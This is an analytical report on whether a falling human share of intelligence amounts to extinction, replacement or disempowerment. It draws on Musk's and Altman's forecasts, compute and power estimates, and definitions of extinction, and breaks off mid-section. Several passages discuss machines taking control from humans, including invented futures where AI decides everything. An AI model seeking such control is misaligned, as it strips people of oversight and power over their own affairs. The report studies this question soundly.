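# Whether a shrinking human share of intelligence amounts to human extinction or replacement

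## Forecasts of a tiny human share, and six futures to judge

The human share of intelligence is the fraction of all intelligence that belongs to humans rather than machines. Not counting animals, it was close to 100% until very recently. Some heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies expect it to fall below half within a few years, and at least one of them expects it to shrink later to a tiny fraction. This fall need not kill anybody, and the human population could keep growing while people became a negligible part of all thinking. It is not obvious whether to call the result extinction, replacement by a successor, a loss of power, or simply a world with a great many machines.

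### The forecasts

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and founder of the AI company xAI, made this forecast in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Patel asked why a dangerous AI would not follow human settlers to Mars. Musk replied that the important thing was consciousness, and that humans would be "a very tiny percentage of all intelligence" if current trends continued. He said AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in "maybe" five or six years, which means 2031 or 2032. He also said human intelligence would later make up less than 1% of the total, but gave no year for this.

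Given these numbers, Musk found it "difficult to imagine" that humans with 1% of the combined intelligence would be in charge of AI. When Patel returned to the point, Musk said that if there were a million times as much silicon intelligence as biological intelligence, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control over that". But he also called himself "very pro-human", said he wanted people to be "along for the ride", and gave reasons for thinking that a curious AI would keep them. He thought the closest thing to a good outcome was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which hugely capable machines run a society of comfortable humans. When Patel told him that his views made him a doomer "in some sense", Musk answered that he was trying to be realistic.

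He held to the forecast in a July interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He guessed that AI would pass the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years and thought it "unlikely" that humans would still be in control in ten. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He replied that the risk was "not zero" and that abundance for everyone was the most likely outcome.

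Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given an earlier date for a weaker claim. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, meaning systems that could eventually run a major company better than any executive or do better research than top scientists. He then said, "If we are right", that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everything outside them. ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) quotes this sentence in full, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) leaves out "If we are right". According to Outlook Business, Altman also granted that his projections about superintelligence could be wrong, though he thought that they "bear serious consideration".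 *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he repeated the forecast a month later at a BlackRock conference in Washington.

Crossing Altman's threshold, the halfway mark, would put the human share below 50%. The share would be slightly lower than the data-centre figure alone implies, because phones and robots also sit outside data centres. Altman's date for this crossing is about three years before Musk's, and he doesn't mention 1% in that sentence.

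Neither man named a unit for his forecast, though Musk spoke at one point of "petawatts of intelligence" and Altman of capacity. Whether anyone can add up intelligence is an open question. Both men also sell what they are forecasting, and Musk's expectations depend partly on his own building plans. In the same conversation, recorded for Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, he predicted that in five years SpaceX will launch at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI hardware into orbit every year, more each year than the cumulative total on Earth. Patel put the world's present total at 20 to 25 gigawatts and estimated that even 100 gigawatts a year would take about 10,000 launches, or more than one an hour. Musk thought 20 or 30 rockets could manage that. The dates are easy to doubt, but a shrinking human share is much harder to dispute, because companies are adding computing hardware far faster than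 the human population grows.

Forecasts of this sort predate today's AI companies. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would outgrow and succeed the people who made them, and he thought of those machines as humanity's offspring. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil set 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", when technical progress becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. He predicted that the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces this figure to the computing capacity that the world would produce in a single year. Kurzweil was therefore comparing one year's output of hardware with the human brains of 2005. This is not quite a human share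 of intelligence, but it suggests a share of a billionth or less.

Kurzweil's forecast also differs from Musk's in that he expected people to merge with their machines. He wrote that in the 2030s "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will predominate". If the machines are part of us, humanity's share of intelligence does not fall, and only the biological portion of that share shrinks. Kurzweil's record as a forecaster is disputed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he rated his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. He also called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, but nobody has built them.

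Simple arithmetic connects these figures. Write H for all human intelligence and M for all machine intelligence, on whatever measure one has chosen. The human share is then

H / (H + M).

Musk and Altman describe the crossing at which M equals H and the human share is 50%. If H then stays fixed and M doubles every year, the rate Kurzweil assumed, the share drops below 1% in the seventh year, when M exceeds 99 times H. M reaches a million times H after about twenty years. If the crossing came in 2031, humans would still hold about 3% in 2036, the year by which Musk doubts that they will be in control. Unless growth is much faster than this, he therefore expects humans to lose control well before their share becomes microscopic.

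### Number, share and control

People discussing this future tend to conflate three quantities: the number of humans, their share of intelligence, and how much control they have. Any one of these can fall while the other two stay the same.

An epidemic in 1900 that killed nine people in ten would have left the human share of intelligence unchanged, because there was almost no machine intelligence at the time. When the population grows but machine intelligence grows faster, the human share falls. Humans can lose control at any share. A state that handed its courts, army and budget to one program of modest ability would have given up control, even though humans still had nearly all the intelligence in the country. Musk thinks it foolish to count on the opposite case, in which humans keep control with a tiny share.

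Control is also the hardest of the three to define exactly, because humans are not one agent. If a dozen people directed all the machines on Earth, humans would in a sense be in control, but almost all of them would have no control themselves. According to Outlook Business, Altman warned in New Delhi that concentrating AI in one company or country could lead to ruin.

### Six futures

The six futures below are invented illustrations, not forecasts. They are meant to hold some features of the world constant while others change.

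- A: Ten billion people live well. They direct machines that hold a million times their intelligence.
- B: Ten billion people live equally well, alongside the same machines. The machines decide everything.
- C: Ten thousand people live in a reserve. The machines decide what happens inside it and outside.
- D: No humans remain. Conscious machines live good lives and continue science and art.
- E: No humans remain. The machines are as busy as in D, but they experience nothing: there is no more going on inside them, from their own point of view, than there is inside a pocket calculator.
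- F: Every person has chosen to become an upload, a mind copied from a biological brain and run on a computer. Nobody forced them, and no biological humans are left.

The next table gives the three quantities for each. The figure for C assumes as much machine intelligence as in A.

| Future | Living humans | Human share | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | about one in a million | humans |
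| B | 10 billion | about one in a million | machines |
| C | 10,000 | about one in a trillion | machines |
| D | none | zero | machines |
| E | none | zero | machines |
| F | none, unless uploads count | zero, unless uploads count | left open |

A and B have the same human share, so somebody who finds B much worse than A must care about control, or something that control protects, rather than the share. Somebody who finds both equally terrible may be objecting to the share itself. Machines decide in both B and C, which differ in how many people there are and how they live. D and E differ only in whether anyone is there to enjoy what the machines do. An outside observer might be unable to tell which had happened, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. The judgment of F depends on whether a person survives being copied. If people do survive it, the ten billion may only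 have changed where they live, but otherwise they have all died because of a mistaken choice.

Each future partly resembles something the forecasters have in mind. Altman's talk of broad access and human agency points towards A. Musk's favourite novels are closer to B. When Patel compared humans with chimpanzees, Musk remarked that people had set up protected zones for chimpanzees. In C, AI does the same for humans. Moravec's machine offspring belong in D if they are conscious and in E if they are not, and Kurzweil's merger leads towards F. If Musk is right about control, A is unattainable at a ratio of a million to one, and the practical choice is among the other five. A is still worth keeping on the list because it is needed to separate the effect of a small share from the effect of lost control.

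The descriptions also leave out whether the machines in A, B and C have experiences of their own, and how the humans in D and E came to an end, which could be through violence, falling birth rates or consent. Some judgements of these futures depend heavily on these details.

### Terms, and the questions to ask

In this report, dilution means a fall in the human share of intelligence while humans go on existing, whatever happens to their number. Extinction means the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*, unless another sense is stated. Replacement means extinction in which machines carry on in place of humans. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would cause extinction without replacement.

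Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real influence over what happens. Ten years under a machine government that people later removed would not count. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value or potential of the long-term future. It can happen with everyone still alive, for instance through a permanent worldwide tyranny, so it is not the same as extinction.

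Judging a future like these six requires answering several separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

- How large is the human share, and on what measure? A forecast of 1% has no clear meaning until someone has said 1% of what.
- Does the future meet a definition of extinction? The plain biological sense is not the only one that philosophers use, and F in particular puts pressure on it.
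- Do humans with a tiny share of intelligence keep any power? Musk's argument is that they cannot, and it rests on the idea that the more intelligent party ends up in charge.
- Is the future an existential catastrophe? The answer depends on how much value the long-term future still holds, which a count of survivors does not settle.
- Would replacement by machines be a loss? On an impartial view, which gives no extra weight to beings because they are human or ours, D might be a very good future. Many people think that it would be a terrible one.
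- Does the proportion matter in itself? On the total view, a population is better the larger the sum of its members' welfare; on the average view, it is better the higher their average welfare. The two can disagree about what happens when a vast number of machines joins a fixed number of contented humans.
- What is a future worth when human values survive only in a minority? Here the important quantity is the minority share, the fraction of all resources used as human values would have them used. It can be far larger or far smaller than the human share of intelligence, and its worth depends on whether those values call for ever more resources or are nearly satisfied with a little.

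## How to measure the human share of intelligence

No instrument measures intelligence directly, so estimates of the human share rely on proxies. The main ones are electrical power, computation, the number of human-equivalent minds, and work done. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 70% to almost 100%, depending on the proxy. The human share is shrinking on all of them, because machines are growing much faster than humanity.

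### How quickly the share falls

With H for human and M for machine intelligence, as before, the human share h is

h = H / (H + M) = 1 / (1 + M/H).

Dividing top and bottom by H gives the second form, which shows that the share depends only on the ratio M/H. The share falls whenever M grows by a larger percentage than H, even if H is growing too. Suppose both start at 100, and a year later H is 101 and M is 260. Humanity has gained a little intelligence, but its share has dropped from 50% to 28%.

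The human share, h, falls slowly at first. With continuous growth, it shrinks at a rate of h(1 − h) times the gap between the two growth rates. Because h(1 − h) is tiny when h is near 100%, largest at 50% and tiny again near zero, the share follows an S-shaped curve. When machines hold 0.1% of the total, doubling M lowers h by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ten such doublings lower it to about 50%.

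If M starts equal to H, the human share falls to 1% after about 6.6 doublings of M (log₂ 99 = 6.63) and to one millionth after about 20.

Turning doublings into years requires a growth rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates the computing power of the world's AI chips from company accounts and sales figures. Its *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and its *AI chip production* gives average growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

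At 2.6-fold growth a year, M doubles every 8.7 months. The human share then takes 4.8 years to fall from parity to 1%, and 14.5 years to fall from parity to one millionth. At the older rate of 3.3-fold a year, these declines take 3.8 and 11.6 years. Human population growth barely matters, since 1% annual growth in H would add less than three weeks to the 4.8 years.

These conversions hold only if the growth lasts, which is doubtful for the longer periods. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would exceed today's world output in under nine years. Epoch AI concludes that the scaling of computing power can't continue for long unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off,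 computing power would still grow as chips improved, but more slowly.

### Electrical power

Power is the easiest of the four to measure, and a watt is the same in a brain and a chip. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains draw about 164 gigawatts (GW). Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The human share of the combined power is therefore 164 / (164 + 55), or about 75%.

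Most of that electricity goes to uses other than AI, such as email, video, payments and company databases. Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper limit for AI alone. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of power capacity and the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chips most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. The AI chips running worldwide had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. If they all needed as much power per unit of computing power as OpenAI's, AI could draw about 18 GW at full capacity, a third of what all data centres draw on average, and the human share would be about 90%.

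It is also unclear what to count as part of a mind. The data-centre figure includes cooling and other overheads, and the human counterpart might be the rest of the body. A resting person uses roughly 100 watts in total, so counting whole bodies raises H to 820 GW and the human share, measured against all data centres, to 94%.

Power is a flawed measure of intelligence because efficiency changes so fast. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. At that rate, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do ten times as many tasks of the same kind each year without changing the human share of power. The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. The human share of power would still be about 60%, although machines would probably be doing vastly more by then.

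On this measure, machines would also need enormous amounts of energy to make the human share tiny. They would have to draw more than 16,000 GW to push it below 1%. The IEA expects its 950 TWh to be around 3% of world electricity demand in 2030, which implies an average world demand of about 3,600 GW. The machines would need more than four times that. A human share of one in a million, as in futures A and B, would take about 164 million GW, which is close to the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

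### Computation

Counting computation is a more direct measure of what brains and chips do with their energy. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation (such as an addition or multiplication) per second, but nobody knows how many FLOP/s to assign to a brain.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. The report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares several ways of making this estimate and draws on conversations with more than 30 experts.

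One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its signals. With about 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ connections per neuron and one firing per neuron per second, about 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's connections each second, and a computer might need one operation or many to imitate each. A second way is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, estimate the computation that job requires, and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, which he estimated was equivalent to 10⁹ calculations a second, and got 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A third way is to calculate an upper limit from the brain's power use. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 10²² bits a second.

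Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for matching the human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that his numbers "should be held lightly".

For machines, Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since installation takes time, 12 to 16 million of these were probably running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. At the top of the range, 16 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.2 × 10²² operations a second.

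If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 8.2 billion people perform 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 256 times the machine total, and the human share is 99.6%. The share is 72% at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain and 99.996% at 10¹⁷. If the chip stock grows by another factor of 2.6 over 2026, the 99.6% share will fall to about 99.0% by the end of that year.

Small differences between percentages near 100 can correspond to large differences in timing. If growth continued at 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2025, machines would reach parity with humans around the end of 2026 at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, in late 2031 at 10¹⁵, in 2036 at 10¹⁷ and in about 2046 at 10²¹. Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays parity by 2.4 years. Musk's forecast that machines will pass humans in 2031 or 2032 happens to match the date for 10¹⁵, although he named no unit.

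Putting Carlsmith's figures into the formula is also a problem because he was estimating how much computation would be enough to match a brain, and he denied that this gives a unique figure "equivalent" to one. He compares the brain to a steel bridge. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to build another bridge across the same river, but this doesn't show that the steel bridge is equivalent to 100,000 bricks, or that 50,000 wouldn't be enough. If less computation is enough to match a brain, H is smaller and so is the human share. On the other hand, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of hardware can't match a brain until someone has written or trained the software, which Carlsmith thought might be very hard.

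Operations per second are also only one part of what makes a computer useful. A chip that can't store or fetch data quickly enough sits idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its connections, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Epoch AI now publishes an index of AI hardware, described in *AI chips*, that includes memory and communication between chips. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, the human share would fall from parity to 1% in three years instead of nearly five.

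### Human-equivalent minds and work done

The third candidate is a headcount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, informally measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution.

The computing power available for running AI models has been growing roughly 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Less than three years later, a better model cost around $0.04. If AI companies used both gains to run more copies, the "AI population" would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

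Forethought doesn't estimate the present AI population in these terms, but its paper gives an illustration starting with 100,000 AI researchers of expert human level, compared with roughly ten million working human researchers. Humans would then contribute 99% of research effort. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold each year, there would be about 1.6 billion of them after three years, and the human share would be about 0.7%. Seven months later, they would outnumber all living people.

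How soon the human share of research effort could fall to 1% depends on when machines reach expert level across all of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this fairly likely within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. The human share then takes 2.9 years to fall from half to 1%, compared with 1.4 years if AI effort grows 25-fold a year.

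A headcount is the most natural reading of a phrase like "more intelligence than all humans combined", and it accounts for better software, which counts of chips leave out. But it requires judging which machines equal a person, and so far no machine has equalled a person at everything. The estimates behind the 25-fold rate also measure prices and chips, not the number of machines equal to a person. Cheaper answers at a fixed level of ability add to the AI population only if that level was already human-level.

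The last candidate is the human share of all the work that minds produce in a year. This comes closest to what most people care about, because it counts results rather than hardware. The available data are narrow. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If we crudely count that 6% as AI work and the rest as human, the human share of new mathematics was about 94%.

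This count could be wrong in either direction. Some mathematicians may use AI without mentioning it, and a paper with a substantial AI contribution may still be mostly human work. Credit can even be impossible to divide in principle. If a proof needed both a human's idea and a machine's calculation, there would be no proof without either one, so each could be credited with all of it, and the shares would add up to 200%.

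Different kinds of work are also hard to add together. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity that data centres use. Reasoning tasks and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. Searches would therefore make up nearly all of the work machines do if it were measured by the number of answers, but very little of it if it were measured by electricity.

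The table puts the results together. Its last two rows cover only research and mathematics, and the research row is hypothetical.

| Measure | Humans | Machines | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, all data centres, 2025 | 164 GW | 55 GW | 75% |
| Power, AI only, end of 2025 | 164 GW | up to 18 GW | about 90% or more |
| Computation, 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain | 8.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² | 72% |
| Computation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²² | 99.6% |
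| Computation, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²² | 99.996% |
| Computation, 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain | 8.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²² | 99.9999996% |
| Researcher-equivalents, illustration | 10 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 94% with no substantial AI contribution credited | 6% with one | 94% |

The shares look fairly close, but the ratio of H to M runs from less than three to about 256 million.

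### Where the sums go wrong

Better data would narrow these ranges, but some of the difficulties come from the idea of adding up intelligence. If you pour one litre of water at 40 degrees into another, you get two litres, still at 40 degrees. Watts, operations and headcounts add up as volume does. Intelligence in the ordinary sense seems to behave more like temperature, since two people who can each just about follow school algebra don't amount to one person who can prove new theorems. IQ scores don't provide a total either, because they rank people against one another, and the sum of 8.2 billion rankings has no meaning.

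If intelligence can't be summed at all, H and M don't exist and neither does the human share. A less drastic view is that what intelligence produces can sometimes be summed. Two translators, for example, translate about twice as many pages as one. The relation is less simple for discoveries, because twice as many researchers can make more or less than twice as many discoveries.

Ability can matter far more than numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. They argue that a group of smarter AIs will often achieve far more than a group of older AIs twice its size. If AIs are smarter than people, a headcount would therefore overstate the human share. But additional researchers bring diminishing returns, since the easier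 discoveries in a field tend to come first. Suppose, for illustration, that what a group discovers grows with the square root of its size. A million machine minds for every human would then discover only a thousand times as much, and the human share of discoveries would be about 0.1%, rather than the 0.0001% that a headcount would give.

Copies of one AI model make a headcount still less reliable. If someone gives a thousand copies the same question, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the thousandth answer adds almost nothing. Statisticians have a formula for this. When any two of N judgements have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

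N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, this number never exceeds 10, however many copies there are. Copies with different jobs are another matter, since a thousand of them can translate a thousand different books. So duplication matters a great deal for judgement and new ideas, and much less for routine labour. Humans duplicate one another as well, as every classroom of children doing the same sums shows, so H needs a discount too, though probably a smaller one.

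Machines' abilities are also uneven across tasks. Humans have performed a negligible share of the world's sums for decades, but nobody thinks that calculators made humans a minor part of the world's intelligence. Forethought notes that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, in some ways the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. If we converted this into people, a program that only predicts protein shapes would rival a large part of a year's work by all the world's researchers.

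General-purpose models are also uneven, though less so. On Epoch AI's scales, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Calculating a single figure for M requires weighting mathematics against programming, and both against comforting a child or judging whether a witness is lying. The data don't supply those weights, so whoever calculates M has to choose them, and the more weight they give to what machines do well, the smaller the human share will be.

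Finally, counting hardware overstates how much thinking AI does, because it includes idle capacity. Between a fifth and two fifths of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. Running chips do not always work at peak speed, and the electrical load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Low demand does not explain the idle capacity, at least for now, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

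Many of the chips in use are also doing work that few people would call thinking. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some of the rest was used to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Brains also do much besides thinking. They use nearly as much energy asleep as awake, and much of their activity controls balance, breathing and movement. Counting only thought would therefore reduce both H and M, and nobody knows by how much.

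### What "less than 1%" can still mean

One version of the claim compares how much mental work humans and machines can do, so it doesn't require adding up minds. Suppose that machines could redo everything human minds accomplish in a year, to the same standard, in less than four days. They could then do humanity's mental work about 99 times over in a year, so humans could reasonably be said to have about 1% of the total capacity. This test is demanding, because machines would fail it if there were a single important task they couldn't do. It is easier to apply to one field at a time. Humans already do far less than 1% of the world's arithmetic, but judging by the number of preprints, they still do far more than 1% of mathematical research.

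A weaker version compares resources, for example by claiming that AI chips will perform 99 times as many operations as all human brains would need. Its meaning is definite once the speaker gives a figure for the brain and says whether idle chips count. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, reaching that ratio would take about 400 billion H100-equivalents, some 25,000 times the number running at the end of 2025. If the number grew 2.6-fold every year, the world would have enough in 2036. But if each needed as much power as OpenAI's did in 2025, together they would use more than 100 times as much electricity as the whole world is projected to use in 2030. So even this version requires either chips that do far more per watt or a great deal of new energy, perhaps in orbit, as Musk proposes.

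The date in such a forecast is much less certain than the direction. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000, which current growth would cover in less than ten years. Someone who doubts that the human share will fall to 1% by 2036 may still have to accept that it will in the 2040s, unless growth slows sharply. The percentage also applies only to what the forecaster has counted. Humans could have less than 1% of computation but a much larger share of new ideas or of the world's wealth, or a smaller one.

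## Whether such a future meets a definition of extinction

Biologists call a species extinct when none of its members is left, so a falling human share of intelligence is not extinction by their definition while any humans remain. Some wider definitions depend on whether the survivors could recover, and others on what their lives are like. Nearly all of these wider definitions leave it unclear who counts as human. The choice of definition has practical consequences because researchers who publish probabilities of "human extinction" from AI have asked about different things.

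### Extinction in biology

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, classes a species as Extinct when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". The passenger pigeon, for example, became extinct in 1914, when the last known bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's reference entry *Human extinction* similarly defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*.

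Under this rule, one living person is enough to prevent extinction, whatever condition that person is in. A, B and C are therefore not extinctions, but D and E are. F is also an extinction unless uploads count as members of the species.

The IUCN has a separate category, Extinct in the Wild, for species that survive only in cultivation, in captivity or well outside their past range. C comes close to it. If the machines feed and manage the people in the reserve as keepers manage zoo animals, a nonhuman biologist might well put humans in this category. But a species that is extinct in the wild still exists, and some have returned to the wild. Przewalski's horse, for example, once lived only in captivity and now has wild herds.

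Biologists also speak of functional extinction, in two senses. In one, a species is functionally extinct when it can no longer breed and recover. The last male northern white rhinoceros died in 2018. Two females remained, so the animal still exists but can't reproduce unaided. Humans could reach this point with thousands of people alive. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. The ten thousand people in C fall inside that range, so nobody can say whether they would last without help. The machines could presumably help by managing who has children with whom or by editing genes, but then the species would depend on the machines to survive.

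In the other sense, a species is functionally extinct when it has become too rare to affect the other species around it. Fur hunters once killed nearly all the sea otters along parts of the Pacific coast of North America. Too few survived to keep down the sea urchins, which multiplied and ate the kelp forests. B is similar in that humans are still there but no longer shape what happens. However, the otters lost their influence by becoming rare, whereas the ten billion people in B still greatly affect other species because they eat, travel and take up land. They have lost political power, which ecology does not measure.

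Conservation biologists rarely try to predict the death of the last animal, because chance plays too large a part once a population is tiny. They often set a quasi-extinction threshold instead, a number below which they treat the population as lost, and estimate the chance of reaching it. In a simple model, a population of N animals grows at an average rate r a year, with random yearly variation of variance v. If r is positive, the chance that the population ever falls to a threshold Q is

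(Q / N)^(2r/v).

Suppose that the ten thousand people in C grow by 1% a year on average, with random swings of about 20% a year (v = 0.04). The exponent is then 0.5. The chance that they ever shrink to one person is 1%, compared with 7% for 50 people and 71% for 5,000. Only the threshold differs between these cases. The model doesn't apply to dilution, because M, the quantity of machine intelligence, doesn't appear in it. Someone could invent a threshold for the human share, such as 1%, but it would lack the biological basis of a population threshold. Small populations are in danger from inbreeding and bad luck, and the existence of many machines doesn't put ten billion people in that danger.

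### Changing species and merging with machines

A species can also disappear without its lineage dying out. Palaeontologists sometimes give different names to the earlier and later parts of one unbroken line of descent because the later animals are so unlike the earlier ones, even though every generation belonged to the same species as its parents. Biologists call this pseudoextinction or phyletic extinction.

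Genetic engineering could do this to humans much faster than evolution does. Merely adding machines to the world would not, because it doesn't change people's descendants. Uploading also fits the model poorly, because an upload is a continuation or copy of one person rather than that person's child.

Genetic swamping is the closest biological model for humans merging with machines. It happens when a species interbreeds with a more numerous relative until no unmixed members remain. Wildcats in Scotland have interbred with domestic cats for so long that nearly all, and perhaps all, of those living in the wild have domestic ancestors. If 5% of the parents in each generation come from outside and hybrids breed as successfully as the rest, the native share of ancestry after t generations is 0.95^t. That is 36% after 20 generations and about 1% after 90. No animal has to die early for this to happen,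 and the population can grow throughout.

This is the only one of the biological models that tracks a share rather than a count, and Kurzweil's forecast also concerns a share. If people attached so much hardware to their brains that living tissue did 1% of their thinking, the biological part of each mind would be swamped, although every person would still be alive.

The comparison with wildcats fails because brain implants aren't inherited. A wildcat's kittens can't get rid of their domestic ancestry, but the children of people with implants would be born with ordinary human brains. A generation that refused the implants would undo the merger, unless parents had also altered their children's genes or people with ordinary brains could no longer cope with the world. Swamping also doesn't describe A or B, where humans and machines remain separate.

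Neanderthals are extinct because none are alive, even though there is probably far more Neanderthal DNA today than when they lived. They died out around 40,000 years ago, after some of them had children with modern humans. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa now carry only about 2% Neanderthal DNA, but across the 6.7 billion people living outside Africa, that adds up to the equivalent of more than 100 million Neanderthal genomes, though most are copies of the same fragments.

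### Torres's six types

The most important question about human extinction may be what comes after it, which biologists seldom need to ask about other species. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of ideas about the end of humanity, distinguishes six types of human extinction.

- Demographic extinction: the number of living humans falls to zero, whether or not it stays there.
- Phyletic extinction: *Homo sapiens* develops into a new, posthuman species.
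- Terminal extinction: the species disappears entirely and forever.
- Final extinction: the species disappears forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: humans leave successors, but these lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.
- Premature extinction: humanity dies out too soon, before it has achieved some important goal.

One event can belong to several of these types. If machines outlived all humans and grew new humans from frozen embryos a century later, that would be a demographic extinction but not a terminal one. In earlier comments on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres used "terminal extinction" only for cases in which humans leave no successors, which the book calls "final extinction".

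Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, applied three of the types to AI. If a badly designed AI killed everyone for the atoms in their bodies and then did nothing but make paperclips, this would be terminal extinction, because the species would be gone. It would also be normative extinction, because a paperclip maker has little of what anyone would want in a successor. But it wouldn't be final extinction, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including the AI that killed us.

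That makes final extinction easy to avoid. If any machine that outlasts us is a successor, an automatic weather station seems to count. A narrower definition would have to specify what a successor needs, which the definition of normative extinction already does. Neither D nor E is therefore final extinction, since machines take over in both. They differ on normative extinction, at least for someone who thinks consciousness is essential.

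A broader reading of normative extinction would include futures in which humans are still alive. Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, describes it as the end of whatever properties we consider important, and says it could happen while the species survives. His example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but what we would call humanity is lost. He suspects that most people in the West would quite readily give up their membership of the species if they could keep their capacity to feel, think, speak and judge. On his reading, even B could be a normative extinction for someone who considers running one's own affairs the essential property. B could not be one under the version that requires successors to have taken our place, because its humans are still there.

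### When people survive but humanity does not

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses cases to give the most developed argument that humanity could end with humans still alive. She begins with the dictionary meaning of "humanity", all living human beings, which fits the biological rule for extinction. She accepts that this definition makes extinction easy to identify, but thinks it fails to capture what people who worry about extinction want to preserve.

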